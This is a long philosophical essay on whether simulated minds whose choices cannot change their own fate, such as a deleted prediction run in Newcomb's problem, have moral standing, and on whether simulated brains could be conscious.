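# Do we have moral obligations to simulated beings whose choices cannot affect their own fate?

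## What does it mean for a simulated being's choices to be idle?

A simulated being is a being whose mental life, if it has one, comes from a running computation. The simulator is whoever starts the computation, controls it and can stop it. If a simulated being copies a particular person, that person is the original. Nobody can yet simulate a whole human mind, and some philosophers doubt that a computation could have a mental life at all. Moral philosophers, philosophers of mind and decision theorists have still written about such beings, including simulated people who deliberate and choose although nothing they choose can change what happens to them.

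Most simulations raise no moral question, because the question arises only when a simulation contains minds. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher Chalmers remarks that cosmologists already simulate the history of galaxies without asking an ethics board. He then imagines an intelligence agency that builds simulated humans with working simulated brains and tortures them to learn how people react. He thinks a natural response is that this is horrific if the simulated humans are conscious and suffer, and perhaps acceptable if they are not.

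A simulated person's choice is idle for her if it cannot change her own fate, though it may change someone else's. It is wholly idle if it cannot change anything for anyone. If she thinks about a problem for a few minutes, makes a decision and then ceases to exist, as she would have whatever she decided, her choice is idle for her. If she also feels no pain, her case is harder than torture, which is easy in one respect because pain is bad for whoever feels it.

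Idle in this sense does not mean unfree. The philosopher J. L. Mackie used the word differently in 1977, when he said it was idle to ask what a person should do if her earlier character already determines her choice. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, reports the remark but uses the ordinary notion of freedom, in which a person is free if she can reconsider and perhaps come to a different conclusion, whether or not determinism is true. If a woman's character made it certain that she would pull a child out of a river, her choice was determined, but it was not idle, because it saved the child.

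### Standing, agency and obligation

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Such a being is called a moral patient. Many philosophers call moral standing "moral status" or "moral considerability". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* distinguishes two ways of understanding it. For utilitarians, a patient's welfare must be included in the calculation that determines which act is best. Most others hold that we have reasons to act for the patient's sake that come before this calculation and may conflict with it. On their view, someone who disregards those reasons without justification acts wrongly and also wrongs the patient.

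Bostrom (2018) gives two examples in *The Interests of Digital Minds*. A man who kicks over someone's pyramid of pebbles may have wronged the builder, but not the pebbles. If a man kicks a dog with its owner's permission, he has not wronged the owner, but he has still done something wrong because he has harmed the dog.

A direct obligation is a duty owed to the being itself. de Kenessey (2019) calls such duties "directed" and gives the example of a bystander with a life preserver, who has an obligation to a drowning swimmer to throw it. Other duties concern a being but are owed to someone else. According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, a person who makes a promise owes the promised act to the person who received the promise. So if a simulator promises an original that he will treat her copy kindly and then does not, he has wronged the original, even if the copy has no inner life.

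Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit might lead them to mistreat humans. Someone could likewise ask simulators to treat simulated beings gently only for the sake of flesh-and-blood people. The Stanford Encyclopedia does not count such reasons as evidence of moral standing, because they are not for the sake of the being treated well. The reasons that come with moral standing are also impartial. They bind every moral agent, even an intelligent Martian, and do not depend on kinship or a contract.

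A moral agent is a being that can act for reasons and be held responsible. Infants are moral patients but not yet moral agents. A faithful simulation of an adult human, if it has a mental life at all, would presumably be both.

### Newcomb's problem

The simulated chooser appears most naturally in a puzzle that Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A player faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already examined her and forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and otherwise left it empty. By the time she deliberates, nobody can change the contents.

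Fifty-seven years of argument have produced no consensus, as Neal observes. The disagreement is about how to evaluate an act.

A causal decision theorist picks the act that will cause the best results. The player cannot affect what is in the box, so it has a fixed probability *p* of being full. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes whatever *p* is.

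An evidential decision theorist picks the act she would most like to learn she had performed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes this rule as conditioning on one's own decision, and notes that the probabilities could come from watching similar people face the same boxes. If the predictor is right with probability *R*, this rule values one-boxing at *R* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is worth more when *R* exceeds 0.5005.

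In functional decision theory, which is newer, the player asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends this approach on the ground that an accurate predictor must contain something that works through the same procedure. It compares the player and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum if both work, even though no signal passes between them. A player who reasons this way one-boxes. So does a follower of updateless decision theory, a close relative, who acts on the policy she would have wanted to adopt before she learned which situation she was in.

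None of this requires a simulated person yet. Causal and evidential theorists disagree even when the predictor is right only somewhat more than half the time, and Neal describes realistic set-ups in which ordinary statistical patterns would make predictions that accurate. But Neal argues that near-perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the player's thoughts. The computer scientist Aaronson had argued much the same, with a humorous example, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005). His player counts the letters in some words that happen to cross her mind, gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. A predictor who can foresee that can foresee anything about her, so Aaronson concludes that he must be running a copy of her. Yudkowsky and Soares say the predictor might use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Notes on scratch paper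 presumably don't contain a person, but how detailed a prediction must be before it contains one is a separate question.

### Ana, and three other cases

Suppose the player is Ana and the predictor works by detailed simulation. He scans her, starts a simulated Ana in front of two simulated boxes and lets her think for ten minutes. He notes whether she takes one box or two, fills the original Ana's boxes accordingly and deletes the simulated Ana. This is a prediction run. A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post about Newcomb's problem, lists nearly the same steps, including one in which the predictor falsely tells the simulated player that he has already made his prediction about her.

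The simulated Ana's choice is idle for her because she will be deleted without ever spending any money, whether she takes one box or two. In a reply to a reader in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, Aaronson allows that the simulated player may vanish right after deciding, having served her only purpose.

The simulated Ana's choice is not idle for the original, though. Neal's earlier paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, explains that the simulated player's choice causes the predictor to put the million in the box or leave it out. So although the simulated Ana is about to disappear, her choice makes a causal difference of $1,000,000 to the original's winnings. That is a thousand times the $1,000 difference made by the original's own choice, which comes after the predictor has filled the boxes.

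A person can care about things other than her own fate. In discussing the puzzle, Aaronson assumes that the simulated player wants only what is good for the original, though he concedes that she might have goals of her own. If she does care about the original, she has a reason to choose carefully even though she gains nothing herself. A dying woman who signs her will is in much the same position, and nobody thinks her signature is pointless.

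A simulated being's choices are seldom all idle. The simulated Ana can spend her ten minutes fretting or humming a tune, which affects how they go for her, even though her choice between the boxes does not.

Now suppose the predictor has recorded the run and, a week later, runs it again step by step. In this replay, a simulated Ana has the same thoughts and reaches the same conclusion. The original Ana took her winnings home days ago, and nobody reads the replay's output. The simulated Ana's choice changes nothing, so it is wholly idle, at least if "change" means "cause to be different". A functional decision theorist might partly disagree, since the replay runs the same procedure whose output determined what went into the box. But even she would not claim that the replay moves any money a second time.

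The case of deletion at a fixed time is much milder. A simulated man lives in a simulated town, and the simulator will shut the program down on Friday whatever anyone in it does. He can still quarrel with his neighbour or make up with her, finish a book, or waste the week. He cannot control only the date of his death, and many people who are not simulated cannot control that either.

In a sealed simulation, no information passes in or out after the start. The people in it may marry, hold elections and harm one another, and their choices matter in all the usual ways to those inside, but never to anyone outside. One way to seal a simulation would be homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on scrambled data without unscrambling it. If nobody holds the keys, nobody outside can ever find out what happened inside. The online discussion *ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted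 computations* is about people in this position.

| Case | What the choice can change for the chooser | For others inside | For people outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction run | Neither her deletion nor any reward | Nobody else is there | Whether the original finds $1,000,000 |
| Replay | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deletion at a fixed time | How the remaining time goes, but not when it ends | How their remaining time goes | Something, if anyone is watching |
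| Sealed simulation | The course of her life | The course of their lives | Nothing |

### Out of contact in one direction or in both

The simulator keeps his power over the simulated being in all these cases. He decides whether she comes into existence and what surrounds her, and he can cut the electricity even to an encrypted computation that he cannot read. She can affect him only through an output that he has chosen to look at, as the simulated Ana does.

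The inhabitants of a disconnected world neither affect us nor are affected by us. An example is people in a galaxy so remote that, because space is expanding, no signal either side sends from now on will ever arrive. A participant in the discussion of encrypted computations writes that he would want existing moral patients beyond event horizons to have their values satisfied too, "if possible". That proviso matters because, if nothing anyone does here can benefit or harm them, it is unclear what act could fulfil or breach a duty to them. Some decision theorists think acausal cooperation could get round this problem, with parties who cannot affect each other each acting on their reasoning about what the other would do.

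A simulator cannot excuse himself by claiming to be powerless, but he has no prospect of reciprocity, since he cannot expect benefits or restraint in return for his own. He could also give up his ability to affect the simulated beings by loading a sealed simulation onto a probe with its own power supply and sending it where no signal could catch it. Its inhabitants would then be as disconnected from him as the people in the remote galaxy, except that he made their world and had every opportunity to make it a decent one.

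### Standing, what others owe her, and what she owes

People who argue about simulations easily confuse three questions: whether the simulated Ana has moral standing, what others owe her, and what she owes others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against inferring a being's moral standing from the strength of the reasons to help it. Some philosophers hold that death is a great loss to an adult human and a small one to a rabbit, so they can think it much more important to save the human without thinking that the human has higher standing. Similarly, people could agree that the simulated Ana has the same moral standing as an ordinary person and still disagree about how much she loses when the predictor deletes her after ten minutes. Conversely, a strict duty to keep her running might come entirely from a promise to the original Ana, in which case the duty would not show whether the simulated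 Ana matters in her own right.

Unlike an infant, who has moral standing but owes nobody anything, the simulated Ana can weigh reasons, if she is conscious at all, so she may have obligations. Suppose the original Ana has promised her winnings to a hospital, and the simulated Ana remembers making the promise. The simulated Ana would lose nothing by taking one box, because she gets nothing either way, and the hospital would get a million dollars. If she knew she was a simulation, it is hard to see what excuse she could give for taking both boxes. But she does not know, and the predictor has told her that the boxes are already filled. In the replay, the same reasoning about the hospital runs again, but the hospital has already either received the million or missed out on it, so the choice makes no difference to it.

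## Does moral standing require the power to affect anything?

The simulated Ana cannot change her own fate, whatever she decides. Philosophers have based moral standing on sentience, desires or interests, rational agency, and relations with others. None of these is the same as the power to change things, but some might depend on it. For example, perhaps nobody can want anything without being disposed to act.

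### Beings that feel but cannot act

Sentientism is the view that sentience is necessary for any moral standing and sufficient for at least the basic kind (van der Deijl 2025). Philosophers disagree about what sentience includes. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) distinguishes a narrow version of the view, which requires felt experience that includes pleasure and pain, from a broad version, which requires only some felt experience.

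Neither version mentions the ability to act. A patient who wakes during an operation under a paralysing drug can do nothing about the pain, but nobody thinks the pain matters less for that reason.

The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined a more extreme case in *Mental Reality* (1994). His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, hopes and disappointments, but no muscles or other means of acting, and not even a tendency to act.

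Strawson was arguing against the theory that desiring something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes this as the most widely held theory of desire. On this theory, a woman with no mangoes in the house can still want one, because she would get one if it were less trouble, but a Weather Watcher cannot want sunshine, because it has no disposition to do anything. Strawson thinks it obviously can, and he ties desire to pleasure and displeasure instead. If he is wrong, the Weather Watchers have no desires that could give them moral standing, even if they seem to long for good weather.

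Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that wanting doesn't require a disposition to act, since people want things they cannot influence, such as the result of a match they are watching. But he asks why pleasure should be any more essential than action. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure too. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. Roughley thinks this attitude, expressible as "let it be sunny", is the core of wanting, though he admits we might not always call it "wanting".

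A defender of the action theory could reply that a wish one can do nothing about is not a real desire. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, points out that bereaved people want someone back even though they know nothing will achieve it, and that it would be wrong to call their desire whimsical. His example of a desire without any disposition to act is a man who hopes, purely out of friendship, that his friend's theory about a distant planet is correct. He does not use grief as an example of this because grieving people usually do things, though not things that could bring anyone back.

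The simulated Ana has all the dispositions of an ordinary woman, so she has desires even on the action theory, and her case doesn't depend on the defence of the Weather Watchers. If she wants to go on living, she can do no more to fulfil that desire than a widow can do to bring back her husband, and the predictor frustrates it when he deletes her.

The nearest real case is people with locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. They are awake and can think, hear and feel, but they cannot speak or move their limbs. Most can still blink and move their eyes up and down. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), by blinking one eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet. Some patients lose even these movements. A nurse who stopped giving a patient painkillers on the day he lost his last voluntary movement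 would wrong him just as much as if she had stopped the day before.

Milligan says that a paralysed person remains an agent, and is frustrated partly because his dispositions to act lead to no action. The Weather Watchers never had such dispositions, so someone with an action-based theory of desire can say that the locked-in patient has desires and the Weather Watchers do not. A sentientist doesn't need this distinction, because both can suffer.

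### Zombies and Vulcans

Chalmers considers the opposite case, a philosophical zombie, which is a near-duplicate of a human being that can do everything a human does but has no conscious experience. In his zombie trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless the driver switches it to another track, where it will kill five zombies. Most people he polled said the driver should switch.

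Zombies lack consciousness, but they could still affect the world by, for example, building bridges or winning elections. If the power to make a difference gave a being full moral standing, five zombies should outweigh one human. Anyone who shares the majority's reaction that they don't therefore has reason to think this power is not enough. That reaction leaves open whether zombies have any standing. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers considers a choice between killing one conscious chicken and killing a whole planet of zombies, and says that in practice he would kill the chicken. One reason he gives is moral uncertainty. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. He also allows that intelligence or agency might give a being some standing without consciousness.

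Chalmers then asks whether a conscious being must be able to feel pleasure or pain to have moral standing. He imagines a philosophical Vulcan, more extreme than the ones in *Star Trek*, who is conscious but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. She may still want to advance science or help the people around her. Chalmers finds the idea of killing her to save an hour's drive "monstrous", and he thinks a Vulcan matters about as much as an ordinary human.

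To support this judgement, he imagines people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as everybody else, it is odd that the tiny step from faint feelings to none makes a huge moral difference. If they matter less, then people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than excitable people, which he thinks is obviously false. A defender of narrow sentientism could consistently answer that feeling nothing at all is a special case and that the line has to fall somewhere, though this would be hard to justify to the Vulcan.

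Other critics doubt the thought experiment itself. Godfrey-Smith is sceptical that a being about as complex as a person could have such a "hole" in its experience. The philosopher Declan Smithies argues that without feelings we have no reasons that justify action. He borrows the example of a man who has a brute urge to turn on radios that doesn't come from wanting to hear the news or enjoying the sound. Chalmers replies that a Vulcan scientist is nothing like this man, because she works towards something she judges important. He adds that neuroscientists find separate brain systems for wanting and liking, and hold that each can operate without the other.

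A predictor is interested only in what Ana chooses, so he might try to save computing power by simulating her reasoning without her feelings. If she were still conscious, she would be like the Vulcans. She would then have the same moral standing as before, if Chalmers is right.

Chalmers also considers beings that do not act. He describes pure thinkers, who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but no senses, feelings or motivation to act, and a version of the Weather Watchers without feelings or motivation. He is inclined to think that both have standing, and that killing a pure thinker would be comparable to killing an ordinary human. He is less sure about a blob on the ocean floor that has only occasional experiences of brightness. Basl, in *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*, denies standing to a similar being that experiences only colours, because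 no colour makes its life go better or worse. Chalmers and Basl disagree about how little experience is enough for standing, but neither makes standing depend on what a being can do.

In *Reality+* Chalmers applies his view to simulated people. He argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the brain it copies. If consciousness is all that matters for moral standing, simulated humans then have the same standing as we do, and it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one ordinary human. He expects some readers to find this unreasonable, and asks them whether, if we were in a simulation ourselves, our simulators would be entitled to kill five of us to save one of them. He also finds it somewhat implausible that brief simulations count for less, which matters for the simulated Ana, who gets only ten minutes. All of this depends on simulated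 brains being conscious, and someone who denies that they would be can accept everything Chalmers says about zombies and treat the simulated Ana as one.

### Having a capacity and having a chance to use it

Some philosophers base standing on agency instead. Wilcox's *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status* (2020) treats the capacity for intentional action as both necessary and sufficient for standing. Delon's *Agential value*, which develops a suggestion by Shelly Kagan, treats agency as one sufficient source of standing, independent of sentience. These accounts seem to make standing more doubtful for a being whose choices have no effect, because one might wonder what agency is worth if it achieves nothing.

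But a capacity is different from an opportunity to use it. A concert pianist on a long flight still has the skill to play the piano, even though there isn't one on board. Wilcox's account concerns the capacity. If agency also required an opportunity, a person who was tied up would lose their moral standing.

There has to be some limit on what counts as a capacity, or everything will have every capacity. Milligan notes that, without a limit, he could claim a disposition to create universes, triggered whenever he becomes a god. A heap of the right chemicals would have a disposition to applaud at the end of an opera, triggered when somebody arranges the heap into a person. He accepts Strawson's rule that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning the thing into an agent. The simulated Ana passes this test because she would spend the money if the predictor left her running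 and let her, and she would not have to become a different sort of being first.

The Weather Watchers are a harder case for Wilcox, who holds that any being with the capacities required for sentience also has agency. If intentional action requires moving something, the Weather Watchers are sentient but have no agency. He could count mental acts as actions, such as deciding to think about last week's storm. Chalmers considers a similar reply about his pure thinkers, who might at least perform the mental act of judging. A locked-in patient can certainly make judgments, and can also spend an afternoon planning a chapter.

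On a Kantian view, persons have standing because they can set their own ends and govern their conduct by reasons. Suppose the simulated Ana thinks of the promise to the hospital, asks herself whether it binds her even when breaking it would be convenient, and takes one box. She has done everything the Kantian cares about, and the predictor deletes her anyway. Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a good will unable to achieve anything, even with the greatest effort, would keep its full worth and shine like a jewel. He was discussing what makes a will good, not who has standing. Still, if failure doesn't diminish a will's worth, it is hard to see why it should take away a person's standing.

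Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* uses Warren Quinn's distinction between a morality of humanity, which is concerned with promoting others' welfare, and a morality of respect, which comes from the authority of rational agents to direct their own lives, even imprudently. A dying woman with an hour to live still has this authority. If she refuses a sedative because she wants to be awake, a doctor who slips it into her drip wrongs her. One might object that the simulated Ana has no life left to run, and so nothing for Kantian respect to protect, but she has ten minutes, and the predictor has already interfered with them by falsely telling her that he made his prediction earlier. A Kantian would object to the lie even if she enjoyed every minute.

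Accounts based on agency may give standing to more simulated beings than sentientism does. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) argues that a being can have the capacities needed for moral agency without being conscious. These capacities include acting, possessing moral concepts and responding to moral reasons. If moral agency is enough for standing, an unconscious program that reasoned about promises exactly as Ana does would have standing too. A sentientist would deny it standing because it has no experiences.

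### The man who could not have done otherwise

People usually excuse someone who had no alternative. The Believer's *An Interview with Galen Strawson* compares the bomber Timothy McVeigh with a mouse that causes the same deaths. The victims' families would grieve in either case, but they would feel no resentment towards the mouse. We hold McVeigh responsible because we think he could have chosen not to do it.

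The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against this idea in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), concluding that a person can be responsible for what he did even though he could not have done otherwise. In his example, a man named Black wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain act, say, a theft. Black would rather not interfere, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide against the theft, he will do whatever it takes to make Jones decide to steal and then do it, perhaps by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to steal for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided stealing, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

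Critics such as David Widerker and Robert Kane have asked how Black knows what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign in Jones guarantees his decision, anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If no sign guarantees it, Black might step in too late, and Jones could have done otherwise. Philosophers still disagree about whether a better version of the case avoids this problem. Even so, the example makes it plausible that responsibility depends on why a person acted, and that an unused power to intervene makes no difference.

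The simulated Ana is in almost the opposite position to Jones. Black has removed Jones's alternatives, but Jones's decision still produces the theft. Ana can choose to take one box or two, but neither choice will keep her alive. She is not responsible for her deletion, since she did nothing to bring it about. She could still be responsible for choosing greedily or generously, and Frankfurt's example suggests that her fixed fate does not excuse her.

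His example doesn't show whether moral standing requires the power to affect anything, because a being can have standing without being responsible for anything, as an infant does. Nobody doubts that Jones has standing, with or without Black. Even if every argument for holding the simulated Ana responsible failed, that would not settle whether the predictor wrongs her.

The simulator cannot dismiss Ana as not a real chooser just because her program always produces the same choice from the same starting point. Determinism is the view that earlier states of the world, together with the laws of nature, fix everything that happens later. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Peter Strawson describes a dispute between pessimists, who think that moral obligation and responsibility have no application if determinism is true, and optimists, who think that both still apply. Neither view gives the simulator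 a reason to exclude only Ana. If determinism is true, earlier events fixed his choices as firmly as hers, and a pessimist would have to say that nobody owes anything to anyone. If it is false, he could feed random numbers from radioactive decay into her program, and her choices would be no more fixed in advance than his.

Nobody knew the simulated Ana's choice before she made it, because the predictor learns it from her thinking. So he also can't say that being predicted makes her different from the original. The original later makes a choice that he already knows, so if being predicted made someone less of a chooser, it would count against the original.

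### McKeown on the means of acting

The most direct argument that power matters to moral standing comes from McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*. He argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to the minds of artificial beings that can feel or think, and too little to their bodies. An aeroplane needs engines to fly, but it would be odd to say that the engines are flying. In the same way, he argues, it is the whole being that thinks, suffers and chooses. What a being can do shapes what it wants and values, so we cannot work out what we owe it by considering its mind alone.

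McKeown illustrates this with Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, who falls in love with a man called Theodore. She has no body of her own and runs on a network spread over many machines. She can talk to thousands of other systems at once and carry on hundreds of love affairs, and Theodore cannot understand how this leaves her love for him undiminished. McKeown thinks that what the two owe each other depends partly on this physical difference between them.

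McKeown describes a prisoner shackled to the wall of a cell. This treatment is wrong largely because the prisoner cannot act on his preferences. McKeown concludes that when we judge how others may treat a being, we must consider whether it can carry out its decisions.

If standing depended on being able to carry out one's decisions, though, shackling the prisoner would reduce his standing, and the jailer would owe him less the more he restrained him. McKeown does not think this. He grants that the prisoner's sentience may be enough for standing, and says elsewhere that having a mind is sufficient. So his argument is best read as being about what we owe to beings with standing. It is a good argument about that, because a simulator who knows only that his subject is conscious does not know whether she longs to walk, and he could wrong her badly by giving her a human mind and no way to move.

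The simulated Ana can reach for a simulated box with a simulated hand, though it is debatable whether this amounts to having a body. If her lack of control over her future matters to the assessment at all, it is something the person in charge must answer for, just as a jailer must answer for a prisoner's shackles.

### Standing as a relation

On another view, a being's moral standing depends entirely on how others are related to it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers because doing so is useful. For example, a court can arrest and sell a ship whose owners are out of reach, and in 2017 New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor. Neither the ship nor the river makes any choices, so a being doesn't need effective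 choices to get this kind of status. It does need recognition, and the simulated Ana has very little, since none of the family and neighbours she remembers knows that she exists. Theories that base standing on mutual benefit would also exclude her, because she has nothing to offer in return.

Leibo and colleagues apply their account to moral as well as legal personhood, and the moral application is hard to accept. If standing were only what a community conferred, a society that conferred none on its slaves would not have wronged them by its own standards, and no further fact would show that it was mistaken. Someone who accepts the account can still argue that the society should adopt better norms, but the obvious reason to adopt them is the slaves' suffering, which existed before anyone recognised their standing.

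Basl makes standing relative in another way. He defines a moral patient as something whose interests agents like us must take into account. He says that immaterial beings who could not affect us would not be required to consider our welfare. He says the same about the inhabitants of other possible worlds, if the philosopher David Lewis was right that all such worlds really exist, because those worlds are causally cut off from ours. He also says that if rocks had a welfare we could never discover, we would either have no obligation to consider it or have an excuse for failing to, and for practical purposes rocks would not be moral patients.

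In these examples, only the agent's power to affect others matters. The immaterial beings have no duties to us because they cannot affect us, whether or not we could affect them. We can also describe the examples without making moral standing relative to the agent. If an immaterial being somehow learned to hurt us, it would seem more natural to say that it had become able to wrong us than that we had begun to matter. On either description, the simulated Ana's inability to change her fate does not reduce her moral standing.

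The simulator can therefore use Basl's exceptions only if he is powerless or ignorant. Someone who runs an encrypted simulation after throwing away the keys may not know how its inhabitants are doing now, though he knew what sort of world he was starting. The predictor is neither powerless nor ignorant, since he controls Ana's run and is recording what she does.

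## When does simulating or predicting a person create someone who matters?

The predictor can wrong the simulated Ana only if his simulation creates someone who matters. Some philosophers think it would not, because no computation has a mental life, however closely it follows a brain. The predictor might also be able to predict Ana's choice without simulating her at all.

### Is a simulated brain like simulated water?

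Functionalists hold that a state counts as a pain or a belief because of the role it plays. A sprained ankle, for example, causes pain, and the pain makes a person wince, complain and keep off the ankle. Brain cells play this role in us, but on the functionalist view silicon chips could play it just as well if they were organised in the right way.

Chalmers supports this view with a thought experiment. A surgeon replaces Ana's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal as the old neurons did, so her behaviour stays the same throughout. If her experience gradually faded, she would at some stage see a tomato as washed-out pink while sincerely insisting that it was bright red. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, so he concludes that her experience would survive. The philosopher Chirimuuta replies that anything able to respond in every way like a neuron would have to be more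 or less a duplicate neuron, which an electronic chip is not.

The most familiar objection to functionalism is that a simulation is not the real thing. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, collect the usual examples, such as that a simulated hurricane produces no wind and a simulated stomach digests no food. But Aaronson points out that a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. The dispute is therefore about whether a mind is more like a physical process, which a simulation only represents, or more like multiplication, which a perfect simulation actually carries out.

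### Brinz on simulating and duplicating

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz, 2026) makes the objection more precise. It treats a scientific model as a mathematical structure plus an interpretation of which measurable properties the variables stand for and which causal processes the rules describe. It defines a simulation as any physical system whose states map onto the mathematical structure. A duplicate must also have those measurable properties and work by those causal processes.

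Brinz's main example is a model of a forest fire on a grid. Each cell is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree. At every step, burning trees set light to their neighbours and then leave empty ground. A laptop simulates this with patterns of electric charge, and nothing burns. Students could put candles on a chessboard and light and remove them by hand according to the rules. The flames would be real, but the fire would spread only by the students' actions. If they instead arranged matches so that each lit the next, the fire would spread by heat, as in a forest. Brinz counts the matches as a duplicate of the forest fire.

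He then applies the distinction to a published model of the brain with a million neurons and half a billion synapses, the junctions between neurons. A duplicate of the brain, relative to this model, would have to meet six criteria:

1. It contains vast numbers of parts with the capacitance, voltage and current of neurons, and others with the measurable properties of synapses.
2. The neuron-like parts fire in spikes.
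3. It runs on the movement of ions.
4. Dopamine and enzymes act on the synapse-like parts.
5. The synapse-like parts change in strength over both the short and the long term.
6. The parts have the right connections to one another.

The simulated Ana fails several of these at once, since an ordinary computer has no dopamine in it.

A functionalist will say that only the brain's computations need duplicating. Brinz relaxes his criteria for this case, because the same computation can run on voltages or magnets. He still requires that some measurable quantity in the machine vary in proportion to each variable in the model, and that the parts interact as they do in the model. A tiny neural network that researchers built from wooden levers, strings and pulleys meets both requirements. A digital computer fails the first because it typically stores a neuron's activity as a number spread over 32 capacitors,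 and no voltage rises in proportion to that activity. Which number the charges represent also depends on a coding convention, whereas which of two cups of tea is hotter does not. The computer fails the second requirement because the capacitors that represent two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those that represent two unconnected ones.

This doesn't yet show that the simulated Ana has no mental life. That would follow only if consciousness required duplication, and on Brinz's account duplication is always relative to a model. A metal artificial heart duplicates a human heart relative to a model of blood flow, while a heart printed from human tissue that cannot pump duplicates one relative to a model of anatomy. To apply this to Ana, we would need to know which model captures whatever makes a brain conscious, and functionalists and their critics disagree about that.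 It is also unclear why a headache should need a voltage that rises in proportion to it. Brinz's point about causal contact is harder to dismiss, because on one leading theory, consciousness depends heavily on how physical parts affect one another.

### When a simulation has the right organisation

Kanai and Ma agree that calling a program a brain simulation does not make it conscious. Their view, intrinsic computational functionalism, is that if consciousness is a matter of computation, the computation must belong to the physical system itself and not depend on how an observer labels its states. They intend this to answer the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that with clever enough labels one could match the changing states of any ordinary object to the steps of any program, so that even a rock would count as running Ana.

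A very small machine illustrates the idea. It has two registers, *x* and *y*, and receives an input *u*. All three are either 0 or 1. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* takes the old value of *x*, flipped if *u* is 1. The machine displays *x*. If it starts with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 and every input is 0, the display runs 1, 0, 1, 0. If someone intervenes at the start and sets *y* to 1, the display stays at 1. Other devices can show the same numbers without working the same way.

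| Device | How it works | Right display for other inputs? | One lasting part for *y*? | The equivalent for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Keeps overwriting two registers | Yes | Yes | A program that keeps updating one stored brain state |
| Unfolded circuit | Uses fresh components at every step | Yes, until it runs out of components | No | A vast circuit with new parts for each instant |
| Lookup table | Stores the display for every history of inputs | Yes | No | A list of what she would do however the ten minutes went |
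| Trace player | Stores one sequence | No | No | A film of her |

A test based only on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the first three devices. Kanai and Ma's test can, because it also covers what would happen inside each device if someone interfered with it. In the loop, one can hold *y* at a fixed value and watch the rest of the run change, but the table has no such value to hold. According to some theories, consciousness needs feedback like the loop's, so the unfolded circuit would not be conscious either. Kanai and Ma leave that open.

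They then set out conditions under which one system fully realises the organisation of another. Applied to Ana's ten minutes, they come to this:

- *The states are the computer's own.* They must be differences that do something in the machine, whatever anyone calls them. If an engineer alters the part of memory that holds Ana's promise to the hospital, her later thoughts must change in a lawful way.
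- *Something actually runs.* A complete scan of Ana's brain, sitting on a disk, fails.
- *The steps correspond.* Whatever state the simulated brain is in, and whatever she sees or hears, the next state must match the one that the original's brain would have entered.
- *They would also have corresponded if things had gone differently.* If the predictor had switched off the light in the fourth minute, or interfered with a few simulated neurons, the inner workings of the simulation would have had to change as the original's would, as well as her words.
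- *Nothing essential lies outside the boundary.* If her nervousness partly consists in a pounding heart, the simulation needs a counterpart of the heart.

None of these conditions requires a long life, so ten minutes is enough. They exclude a film of Ana, but it remains open whether they also exclude a second run of the whole program. If consciousness depends on this sort of organisation and the predictor's program has it, the simulated Ana is conscious, just as the original would have been in that room. Kanai and Ma admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. Because no simulation would match a noisy brain exactly, they also allow approximate matches, assuming that small differences in organisation make only small differences to experience.

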